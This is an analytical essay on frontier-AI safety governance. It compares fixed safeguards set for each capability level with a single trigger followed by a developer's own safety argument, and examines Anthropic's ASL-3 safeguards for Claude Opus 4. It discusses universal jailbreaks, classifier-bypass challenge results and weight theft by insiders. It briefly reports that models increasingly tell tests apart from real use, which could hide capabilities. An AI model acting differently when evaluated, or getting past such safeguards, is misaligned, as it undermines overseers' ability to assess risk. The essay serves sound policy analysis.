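# Fixed safeguards for each capability level, or one trigger and a developer's own safety argument: two designs for governing frontier AI

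## The two designs and what each has to get right

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on their own, and some of those skills could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2023, developers have published policies on what protections these models need and when. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised frameworks stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK Government, they also promised not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that line. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve company policies. California, New York and the European Union have since written related duties into law.

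Frontier AI safety rules follow two main designs. One is a ladder of capability levels, with the safeguards for each level specified in advance. The other has a single trigger. Once a model or a company meets the condition, the developer must write its own safety and security protocol (a document on how it will assess and reduce severe risks) or a risk argument (a reasoned case, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable). A ladder depends heavily on the levels being set in the right places, while a single trigger depends on the developer reasoning well after meeting the condition. Regimes differ considerably in how heavily they depend on these judgments and in who checks them.

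### Why safeguards follow capability

Strong safeguards are expensive, and they add almost no protection when a model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the usual solution, the if-then commitment. A developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal is political. Someone who thinks dangerous models will never arrive can sign the same commitment as someone who expects them next year, because the sceptic expects to pay for little more than testing.

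The paper's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in a model that, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards. It can serve as a trigger, which is any condition that brings a duty into force. Other possible triggers are the amount of computing power used in training and a company's yearly revenue. Accountants can check revenue and a developer can count its training operations, but neither figure is good evidence of whether a model could help someone make weapons. A capability threshold is based on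 the dangerous ability itself, which is harder to measure.

Deployment safeguards stop users from misusing a model. They include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Security safeguards stop outsiders from stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Carnegie Endowment example calls for both because neither is enough alone. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so even the best classifier doesn't help after a theft. Securing the weights, in turn, doesn't stop a customer who finds a jailbreak, a pattern of dialogue that gets a model past its restrictions.

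### One model under both designs

Take an invented model, Heron, fresh from training.

On a ladder, the developer must next find Heron's level. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would tell novices to make a weapon with Heron's help and compare them with a control group. The Carnegie Endowment paper lists progressively cheaper and less realistic substitutes, from laboratory work on a pathogen that cannot spread between people to written biology questions. Most tests in 2024 were cheap and easier than the real task. If Heron does badly on them, it probably falls short of the threshold. If it does well, the developer learns little except that a harder test is needed.

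Developers can therefore leave a buffer and act when tests put a model near the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers did this in 2025, applying heightened safeguards as a precaution when they saw early warnings or could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

If Heron reaches level 3, the developer looks up the safeguards that the table's writers judged sufficient for that level before Heron existed. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, the framework of the Emirati company G42 requires real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and access controls at level 2, and phased rollouts, encryption and access controls involving several parties at level 3. Anthropic's ASL-3, a set of safeguards aimed mainly at non-state attackers, is a better-known example.

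The second design uses a single trigger, such as a fixed amount of training compute. Heron is covered as soon as its training run passes that threshold, even if nobody knows yet what it can do. The developer then has to write down which severe harms Heron might make possible, how it will test for them, which safeguards it will use and, in the more demanding regimes, why the remaining risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 requires a document of this kind, called a frontier AI framework. The most structured form of risk argument is a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context.

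A developer that writes its own safety argument may run the same tests, and end up with the same filters and secured servers, as it would under fixed safeguards for each capability level. But it chooses these measures itself, and outsiders have to judge them mostly by the reasons it gives.

Many real policies fall between the two designs. Amazon's sets capability thresholds, as a policy with fixed safeguards does, but then bars public deployment of a model that meets them "without appropriate risk mitigation measures". What the policy requires depends almost entirely on the meaning of "appropriate", which Amazon specifies only after a model has crossed a threshold.

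### The judgements, and how much rests on each

Either way, somebody has to get the same four things right.

| Judgement | On a ladder | Under a single trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed the line? | Testers must place the model at a level | Simple for compute or revenue; as hard as on a ladder for a capability |
| Do the safeguards fit the danger? | The rule's authors answer in advance, for every model at that level | The developer answers in its protocol, for the model it has |
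| Do the safeguards work? | Testers compare them with the standard for the level | The developer offers evidence, and someone may or may not probe it |
| Who decides? | Whoever declares the level and signs off the safeguards | Whoever accepts the argument, if anyone has to |

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is difficult because companies define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber-attack thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI defines its "High" level by what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by an outcome, the additional expected harm at severe scale. The same model can therefore be over OpenAI's threshold and under Google DeepMind's.

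Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for access through a public online service, less for vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. So whether a model crosses an outcome threshold can change even when the model does not. An outcome threshold also needs several estimates, while a capability threshold needs one. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures as illustrative.

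Tests could also miss a dangerous capability before release, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. If safeguards are fixed for each capability level, a model assigned to the wrong level directly gets the wrong safeguards. With a single compute trigger, the problem arises later, when the developer cites the same tests in its safety argument.

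Developers cannot always specify in advance which safeguards a danger will require at each capability level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named sophisticated cyber-attacks as a possible serious risk but, as Anterola and colleagues note, left the threshold and the required safeguards "not clear at present". A single trigger postpones the question until there is a model to study. By then the firm has a product waiting for release, which is a bad time to learn that it needs six more months of security work.

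Both designs leave open whether the safeguards work. Developers use red teams, people who attack a system to find its weak points. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access, and Bengio and colleagues warn against treating such a result as proof of low risk. They also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot see, so an outsider may be unable to confirm even that a model has crossed a threshold.

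How much each of these judgements matters depends on the regime. We can measure this by a judgement's epistemic weight, which is the share of the remaining risk that comes from that judgement being wrong. If *R* is the risk that remains with the whole regime running, and *r* is the part of it caused by a misplaced threshold, then the threshold's weight is *r* / *R*. Some harms require two mistakes, such as a missed crossing and a weak filter, and an analyst then has to choose how to divide the risk between them. Choosing the wrong person to decide causes harm mostly by letting other mistakes through.

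Weight shows where a checker's effort would do the most good. It is a share of a regime's risk, so it doesn't measure how safe the regime is overall, and a very safe regime could have nearly all its weight on one test. A ladder should have much of its weight on the placing of levels and the table of safeguards. If a compute trigger is set well below any dangerous model, hardly any of the risk comes from the trigger missing one, and nearly all of it comes from the safety argument being unsound. Calculating the weights requires estimates of how often each judgement fails and how much harm follows.

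### Rules that name a measure, an outcome or a plan

Regulators faced this choice long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. Technology-based rules specify the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. Performance-based rules specify an outcome, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the firm decide how to meet it. Management-based rules require the firm to plan. The paper's leading example is HACCP, a food-safety system in which a processor must identify its own hazards, find the points in production where it can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records.

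Requiring a particular outcome works when government can assess that outcome cheaply, and requiring particular measures works when firms are similar and their technology is stable. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring plans, because the firm knows far more about its own risks than the regulator does.

Frontier AI clearly fails the test for outcome rules, since the outcome is a rare catastrophe. It is more debatable whether it also fails the test for naming measures. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. But much of the variety they describe is between uses, from cancer screening to film recommendations, and the few developers of frontier models build rather similar systems. That leaves the speed of change, which may be enough on its own to rule out fixed rules,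 since a list of required classifiers could be out of date within a year.

The single-trigger design is almost exactly management-based regulation. US workplace-safety rules for chemical plants work the same way. Holding more than a specified quantity of a listed chemical triggers the rules, and the firm must then do its own analysis of what could go wrong and write operating procedures to prevent it.

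A ladder of fixed safeguards for each capability level is harder to classify because it can require both specific measures, such as encryption and prompt filters, and outcomes, such as terrorists being highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Nobody can observe that outcome directly, so the developer still has to argue that its security achieves it.

The two designs can also be combined. A developer that must by law write a protocol can use its own ladder as the plan. Regulators mix the types too. The US Department of Agriculture set limits for *Salmonella* on top of its planning rules for meat plants. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for AI where a risk is specific enough. They point out that even a pure planning duty needs a threshold for when it applies, a statement of what the plan must contain and people to oversee it.

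Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place specific rules and broad principles on a spectrum. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt more easily. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They base this advice partly on the assumption that regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules for it.

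### A duty to write and a duty to convince

A law can require firms to write a plan without requiring them to carry it out. Massachusetts does this with heavy users of toxic chemicals, who must write plans for using less and have each plan certified by a state-authorised planner. Using fewer chemicals often saves money, which helps explain why about 80 per cent of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of their planned projects. AI developers have less financial reason to protect model weights against a capable thief, because doing so is mostly a cost and much of the benefit goes to people who are not their customers.

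Forcing firms to follow their own plans creates a different problem, because it can discourage them from planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth up to $100,000 to it. There is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will then make the firm carry out at a cost of $2 million. That lowers the expected value to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan. A developer bound by its own protocol has a similar reason to list few hazards and promise little.

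Neither duty requires the firm to convince anyone that its plan is adequate. It has to do that only if someone with the power to reject the plan reviews it. Canada required fish processors to get their food-safety plans approved before using them, while the United States let processors start and inspected the plans later. Three years into the American program, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, in 42 cases because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Those were under 1 per cent of the plants it oversaw, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Still, the most common fault was a gap in the reasoning, which is also the main fault to worry about in a developer's risk argument.

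The programme may still have worked. *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent depending on the product, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that the figures do not control for other causes. A flawed plan can be better than none, and in food safety regulators can test samples to see whether it is, but developers and regulators trying to prevent a rare catastrophe have no comparable measurements.

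The meat plants also bear on the assumption that Schuett and colleagues make about regulators. Government inspectors were on site continuously and could see whether a plant followed its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans they had. Writing detailed rules for those plants might have gone no better. An AI regulator would at least have far fewer companies to oversee. The American chemical-safety rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, too many to approve in advance. A small office could read every frontier developer's protocol, but it would need staff who could tell when a protocol had missed a hazard.

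## Anthropic's ASL-3 standards and their first use on Claude Opus 4

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known policy that sets safeguards for each capability level, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) modelled the levels loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's graded standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Because the upper AI levels would cover models that nobody had built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, Anthropic specified safeguards only for ASL-2, which applied to its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

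Anthropic kept its system of safety levels until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and replaced the levels it had not yet defined with required arguments. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the older policy as one that defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. That description is accurate in outline, but between 2023 and 2025 Anthropic moved much of the detail of ASL-3 out of the policy and into reports it would produce once it had a model to write about.

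### From named controls to headings

The security goal in the 2023 policy was that non-state attackers should be unlikely to be able to steal an ASL-3 model's weights, and that states should be unable to do so without significant expense. To meet this goal, Anthropic committed to requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive actions, letting employees' computers run only approved software, giving staff access to weights through managed interfaces instead of downloads, and planting honeypots, which are decoys that expose intruders. For deployment, it promised to keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It expected world-class experts to spend many dozens of hours or more on each topic trying to break the safeguards.

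Someone with access to the company's records could have checked several of these promises. Others were vague from the start, such as the same security list's calls for "diverse security experience" and "funding for substantial capacity".

Anthropic released version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. In the changelog, it called the new ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

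| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | World-class experts, many dozens of hours per topic | Tests showing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently; no set hours |
| Logs | At least 30 days | "Any necessary retention" |
| Fixing jailbreaks | Promptly, for example within half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur | Promptly enough to deny attackers any meaningful gain |
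| Access to weights | Managed interfaces and approval by several people | Access controls, with minimal and monitored access to weights |
| State attackers | Theft only at significant expense | Out of scope if they specifically target Anthropic |
| Security staff | No figure | Roughly 5–10 per cent of employees |
| Tests of capability | Set tests with a sixfold safety buffer, at least every three months | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold, with the time limit extended to six months |

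The later version is more exact only in its staffing figure. Everywhere else, Anthropic replaced measures with results, and somebody has to judge whether the company has achieved them.

Anthropic had practical reasons for the change. Specific methods went out of date as research moved on, fixed tests could miss new risks, and the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often at the expense of quality. The company had also broken some of its more specific rules. In the policy's online version history, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year, all of which it considered to pose minimal risk. One round of tests ran three days late. Staff changed the autonomy tests without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests were not designed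 to establish the sixfold buffer, because no available technique could measure such a margin with confidence. The missing buffer matters much more than the late tests, because Anthropic had promised an exact safety margin before it knew how to measure one.

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it kept the controls in a long list of planned ASL-3 safeguards on its website. The list included approval by several people for access to model weights, approved software, and decoys such as fake weights. The company called these descriptions "non-binding", and dropping an item would no longer have broken the policy.

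A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong objected that "practically nothing is predefined" any more. The commenter said employees would design the tests as they went along and send the evidence to a chief executive with strong commercial reasons to release the model. The worry about the chief executive is fair, but "practically nothing" is an overstatement. Anthropic still specified in advance which attackers it had to stop, what a safeguards plan had to cover and the consequences of falling short.

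### What version 2.2 required

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective from 14 May 2025, applied to Claude Opus 4. It required both the ASL-3 deployment standard and the ASL-3 security standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. Anthropic compared what such people could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. A separate threshold for automating AI research required the security standard and a written argument.

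That definition depends on the word "significantly", and Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The public could therefore tell what kind of ability would trigger ASL-3, but not how much of it.

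The deployment standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and the security standard required it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To show that it met both requirements, Anthropic had to satisfy eleven criteria.

| Standard | Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
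| Deployment | Threat modelling | Make a "compelling case" that it has mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | Argument |
| Deployment | Defence in depth | Build several layers of defence | Measure, with the choice of layers open |
| Deployment | Red-teaming | Run tests that demonstrate that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Measure, plus an argument about the result |
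| Deployment | Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix breaches quickly enough | Argument |
| Deployment | Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show an acceptable risk, and set a process for reviewing it | Procedure |
| Deployment | Trusted users | Set criteria for giving vetted users a less restricted model, and demonstrate that other controls make up for it | Procedure, plus an argument |
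| Deployment | Third-party environments | Document how models on partners' systems meet the criteria | Document |
| Security | Threat modelling | Follow good practice in linking threats, assets and routes of attack | Procedure |
| Security | Security frameworks | Follow industry standards on access, the software supply chain, monitoring, staffing and existing guidance | Measures, mostly named by category |
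| Security | Audits | Plan audits and report the findings to management | Procedure |
| Security | Third-party environments | Document how models on partners' systems meet the criteria | Document |

The standards were less of a checklist than they look. Only one of the eleven criteria uses the words "compelling case", but before going ahead, Anthropic also had to write a Safeguards Report making "an affirmative case" that it had satisfied all of them. Even where a criterion names a measure, the company had to argue that it had done enough of it.

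The security standard comes closer to fixed safeguards. Anthropic named encryption, physical security, software inventories, log management and traps for intruders, although it only "expected" its security programme to include them. The only number attached to a safeguard in either standard is the expectation that 5–10 per cent of employees would work on security or related tasks. That figure is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether a thief could get the weights, because a large security team can still overlook a vulnerability.

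Anthropic declined to specify the hours of red-teaming, the level of access or the criteria for passing and failing, arguing that a sensible pass mark depends on other defences. This is reasonable as engineering, because a company that spots a jailbreak within an hour and fixes it the same day can tolerate more jailbreaks than one that takes a month. But it also means that the policy provides no way to decide whether the safeguards have failed if red-teamers break through.

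Anthropic was much more specific about which attackers it had to keep out. The security standard covered politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and, with some exceptions, the company's own employees. It also covered state programmes that use known techniques against many targets. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

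Anthropic's reason for leaving the strongest attackers out of the security standard depends on the capability threshold. The company wrote that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. If its tests underrated the model, Anthropic would also have protected the weights against too narrow a range of attackers.

If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 in time, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until it met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps only rarely. Under the policy, Anthropic might also lower its own requirements, say so publicly and press the US government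 to regulate if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether the safeguards were sufficient. Before deployment, they had to share that decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy. About once a year, an outside firm would review whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. It would not assess whether the safeguards worked, so nobody outside the company had to accept Anthropic's argument that the safeguards were sufficient before the model went on sale.

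### Acting as though the threshold had been crossed

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could forgo stronger safeguards only after showing, in several steps, that a model was not dangerous enough to need them.

Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if its improvement on relevant tests was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic also required a new round of full testing after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

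Anthropic had to assess a notably more capable model comprehensively. This meant mapping the most likely and most serious threats, and running tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats required. Because a thief could remove the model's safety training, staff had to test a version without it, using the kind of tools and expert prompting that a real attacker could obtain. They also had to forecast informally whether the scores would rise before the next round of testing.

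If all this showed that the model was far enough below the threshold, ASL-2 still applied. If not, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant applying ASL-3 and checking separately that the model did not need ASL-4. The company anticipated that it might be unable to rule out the danger for a substantial period, even if the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

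The rule makes the exact placing of the ASL-3 threshold matter much less. When testers are unsure, a wrong decision will probably mean that Anthropic spends money on unnecessary security and blocks some legitimate users, both of which it can reverse. But the rule helps only if the people in charge admit that they are unsure, and those same people want to release the model. It also doesn't help if the first check fails to detect how much a model has improved, so that the model never reaches the comprehensive assessment.

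Anthropic defined the next weapons threshold as the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams. It expected a model that reached this threshold to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet written but undertook to describe before training or deploying such a model. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 was above this threshold, acting as though the model had crossed it would have meant applying safeguards that had not been written.

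On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, journalist Garrison Lovely recalled in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the promise had also covered the detailed warning tests, which were still missing. Lovely is right about the wording of the original promise. Anthropic had dropped it openly, though not prominently. In the changelog entry for version 2.1, of March 2025, the company explained that it had decided not to keep the commitment because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

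That explanation is an admission of a general problem with tiered systems. A single level fits a whole model badly, because the model may be well above the threshold in biology and far below it in AI research. Since version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic had used "ASL" to mean a set of safeguards rather than a class of models, so it could match safeguards to one capability at a time.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude Opus 4

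Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3. Its previous most capable model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the weapons threshold to stay at ASL-2. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for parts of the work of making a biological weapon. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put ASL-3 in place for its next most advanced model without waiting to find out whether the model needed it. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in advance and to get practice in running them.

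Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks. Some of the outside red-teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, evaluated alongside it, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

The evidence was mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the models, as saying that red-teamers saw "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon. But both new models made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding, and Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on some automated biology tests. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also covers trials of how much the model helped people, longer written tasks and knowledge questions. After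 considering all this evidence, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help that ASL-3 was meant to address.

Anthropic also could not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold. It explained that testing for dangerous abilities is inherently difficult, and that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Good results on substitute tests could not settle the question, and Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model.

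Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 once the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, although its announcement described the decision as proactive and said that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. Calling the protections provisional did make one practical difference, since Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

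### The safeguards and the criteria

The main new deployment safeguard was a set of language models used as classifiers, which blocked a narrow range of dangerous material as it appeared. Slower, more powerful classifiers checked the traffic afterwards for anything missed. Anthropic also paid outside researchers who reported jailbreaks, hired firms to watch for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and prepared ways to retrain the classifiers against new ones. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some scientists, could apply to be vetted for an exemption.

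These measures targeted universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past the safeguards across many questions. They were not meant to stop a user from extracting a single commonly available fact. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was considering whether to extend the classifiers to those as well.

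Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needed access to weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Company computers ran only approved software. The most unusual control was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that, with a low enough limit, stealing them would take long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

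Several of these controls were on the 2023 list. Anthropic had removed them from the binding text but built them anyway. This is some evidence for the company's view that it could drop the prescriptive wording and keep the substance, but it isn't proof, because outsiders know only about the controls the company chose to describe.

Anthropic used two tables to show which measures addressed which criteria. For defence in depth, it listed the classifiers, later monitoring, payments for reported jailbreaks and outside intelligence firms. For rapid remediation, it listed its techniques for responding to jailbreaks. For staffing, it reported that 5.2 per cent of employees worked on security and related tasks, just inside the expected range. For audits, it cited outside assessments, penetration tests (simulated break-ins by hired experts) and several security certifications.

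The tables show that Anthropic had at least one entry under every heading, but not that its measures were sufficient. The payment scheme for jailbreaks appears under four of the seven deployment criteria. One measure can legitimately serve several purposes, but the number of entries therefore overstates the number of separate defences. The only entry under deployment threat modelling, the one criterion that explicitly requires a compelling case, is "expert engagements". Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the published and redacted version of the company's affirmative case, summarises the threats but omits their details, which the company kept internal. The company also withheld its documentation on partners' systems.

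There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a full list of the ways to misuse a model would help people who want to misuse it. But it means that readers outside the company cannot judge the premise on which the rest depends.

### Robust, or merely difficult to break

The deployment standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic adopted a "largely qualitative" interpretation of this requirement. Under this reading, it had to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals make and use CBRN weapons, and put "significant obstacles" along them. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path, including very unlikely ones, or to block the likely ones every time.

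Anthropic defended the looser reading partly by arguing that nobody can put a well-founded number on the risk of an AI-assisted attack, so a numerical target would have been spurious. The policy also required the company to find and fix breaches quickly, which would make no sense if it had promised there would be none. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could use widely available universal jailbreaks, and the company said its commitment was to end that situation.

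These are fair points against demanding perfection. They do less to justify "significant obstacles", which in ordinary English is much weaker than "robust". A stricter standard could still stop short of perfection, for example by setting a maximum time that a serious jailbreak may stay open. Anthropic chose its interpretation in the same document in which it argued that it had met the standard, and no outsider had to agree with the interpretation or the argument.

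Anthropic argued that a person without expertise would need dozens of exchanges with the model over weeks or months to make a weapon of this kind. To get that help, they would need a universal jailbreak that did not badly damage the quality of the answers. Such jailbreaks were hard to find with the classifiers in place. If one became public, Anthropic would probably hear of it soon and be able to block it, often within days. Anthropic therefore expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

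That is three to six days a month. Whether that is acceptable depends almost entirely on how long someone is assumed to need guidance. A person who needs it steadily for two months would keep losing access and might give up, but one who could get a workable plan from a single long session would only have to wait for a day when they had access. Anthropic recognised this second possibility, said it could not be confident how likely it was, and provisionally left it out of the main analysis. It still expected its safeguards to reduce the danger in such cases, but was less sure of this.

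The strongest evidence that jailbreaks were hard to find came from a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on a first question, only four did so on all eight questions, after an average of about 50 hours of work each. But those classifiers screened for a different class of weapon than the ones protecting Opus 4 did. Anthropic also pointed out that the production classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, so they might be easier to beat. In automated tests, the version it planned to release did better than the older system against attacks that outside testers had already devised, but these tests could not show how it would fare against new attacks.

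Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks in this later work. In 2023, Anthropic had said that experts should try and fail to extract seriously dangerous help. By 2025, the standard required only that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get such help "consistently", and Anthropic could count its ability to fix weaknesses in its favour. It reported that it had effective fixes for all the jailbreaks and concluded that it met the standard. Because the policy set no pass mark, a sceptic could read it correctly and conclude from the same results that Anthropic had not met the standard.

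The monitoring criterion might have filled the gap, because it required Anthropic to state in advance what evidence would show an acceptable risk. Anthropic responded with a list of things to watch, such as public jailbreaks, stolen login credentials of exempted customers and the price of jailbreaks on black markets. It also committed that, if it learned of a change that materially weakened its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. For most items on the list, though, the report sets no level at which the risk stops being acceptable, and it presents the possible responses as examples rather than commitments.

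### The change eight days earlier

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, and its only substantive change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had promised controls against most threats from insiders, meaning people who could abuse their position in the company. The only exception was "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, defined as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. Only employees with neither kind of access remained in scope.

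So the word "sophisticated" had come to describe a person's access, whatever their skill. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify.

Anthropic made the change because it expected a weapons catastrophe to involve large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, and it considered a universal jailbreak a more likely cause of that than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights and that they did not significantly affect the level of risk. In the version history, Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision".

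Critics replied that nobody outside the company could tell how minor the exclusion was. Anthropic had not said which systems "process model weights" or how many people could request access to them. If the phrase covered most of the technical staff, the exclusion was large. Stolen weights could also spread widely even if the thief had some other motive, such as selling a valuable product, and then anyone could use the model without classifiers. This possibility weakens Anthropic's reasoning, which compares the likelihood of theft and jailbreaks, because Anthropic can patch a jailbreak within days but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

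The critics also argued that outside hackers usually break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own staff is unlikely to be "highly protected" against organised criminals. This is less convincing in Anthropic's case, because the standard still covered criminal groups and the company planned for hijacked accounts. Its rule that a second person must approve access to weights protects against stolen accounts as well as dishonest employees, though how well depends on how carefully the second person checks.

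The timing also raised questions. If Anthropic already met the old standard, it is hard to see why it changed the rule days before the launch. If it did not, it might have been in breach of its policy from the moment it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. There could be an innocent explanation, such as that Anthropic relied for a while on interim measures that were too burdensome to keep, or that it found a problem in a late security review and then covered it in some other way. It has published nothing that would settle the matter. Lovely, replying to a reader, considered the rule change a more significant retreat than the missing definition of ASL-4.

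### How much the ladder fixed

For Opus 4, the policy's rule for cases of doubt largely dealt with the risk of misjudging whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Some risk remained in Anthropic's conclusions that the model did not need ASL-4 and that weaker models such as Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2. The remaining uncertainty was mainly about whether the safeguards were adequate, for which the policy provided a goal, a list of attackers and eleven headings. Anthropic worked out the rest in 2025, much as a developer does under a single trigger, and approved the result itself.

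A policy that listed exact controls for each capability level would have depended more on the judgment of the people who wrote it. If Anthropic had kept its 2023 list unchanged, it would have been easier to tell whether the company had broken its commitments, but the list might not have made the model any safer. For example, it did not include the limit on the rate of outgoing data or the particular kind of classifier the company relied on most.

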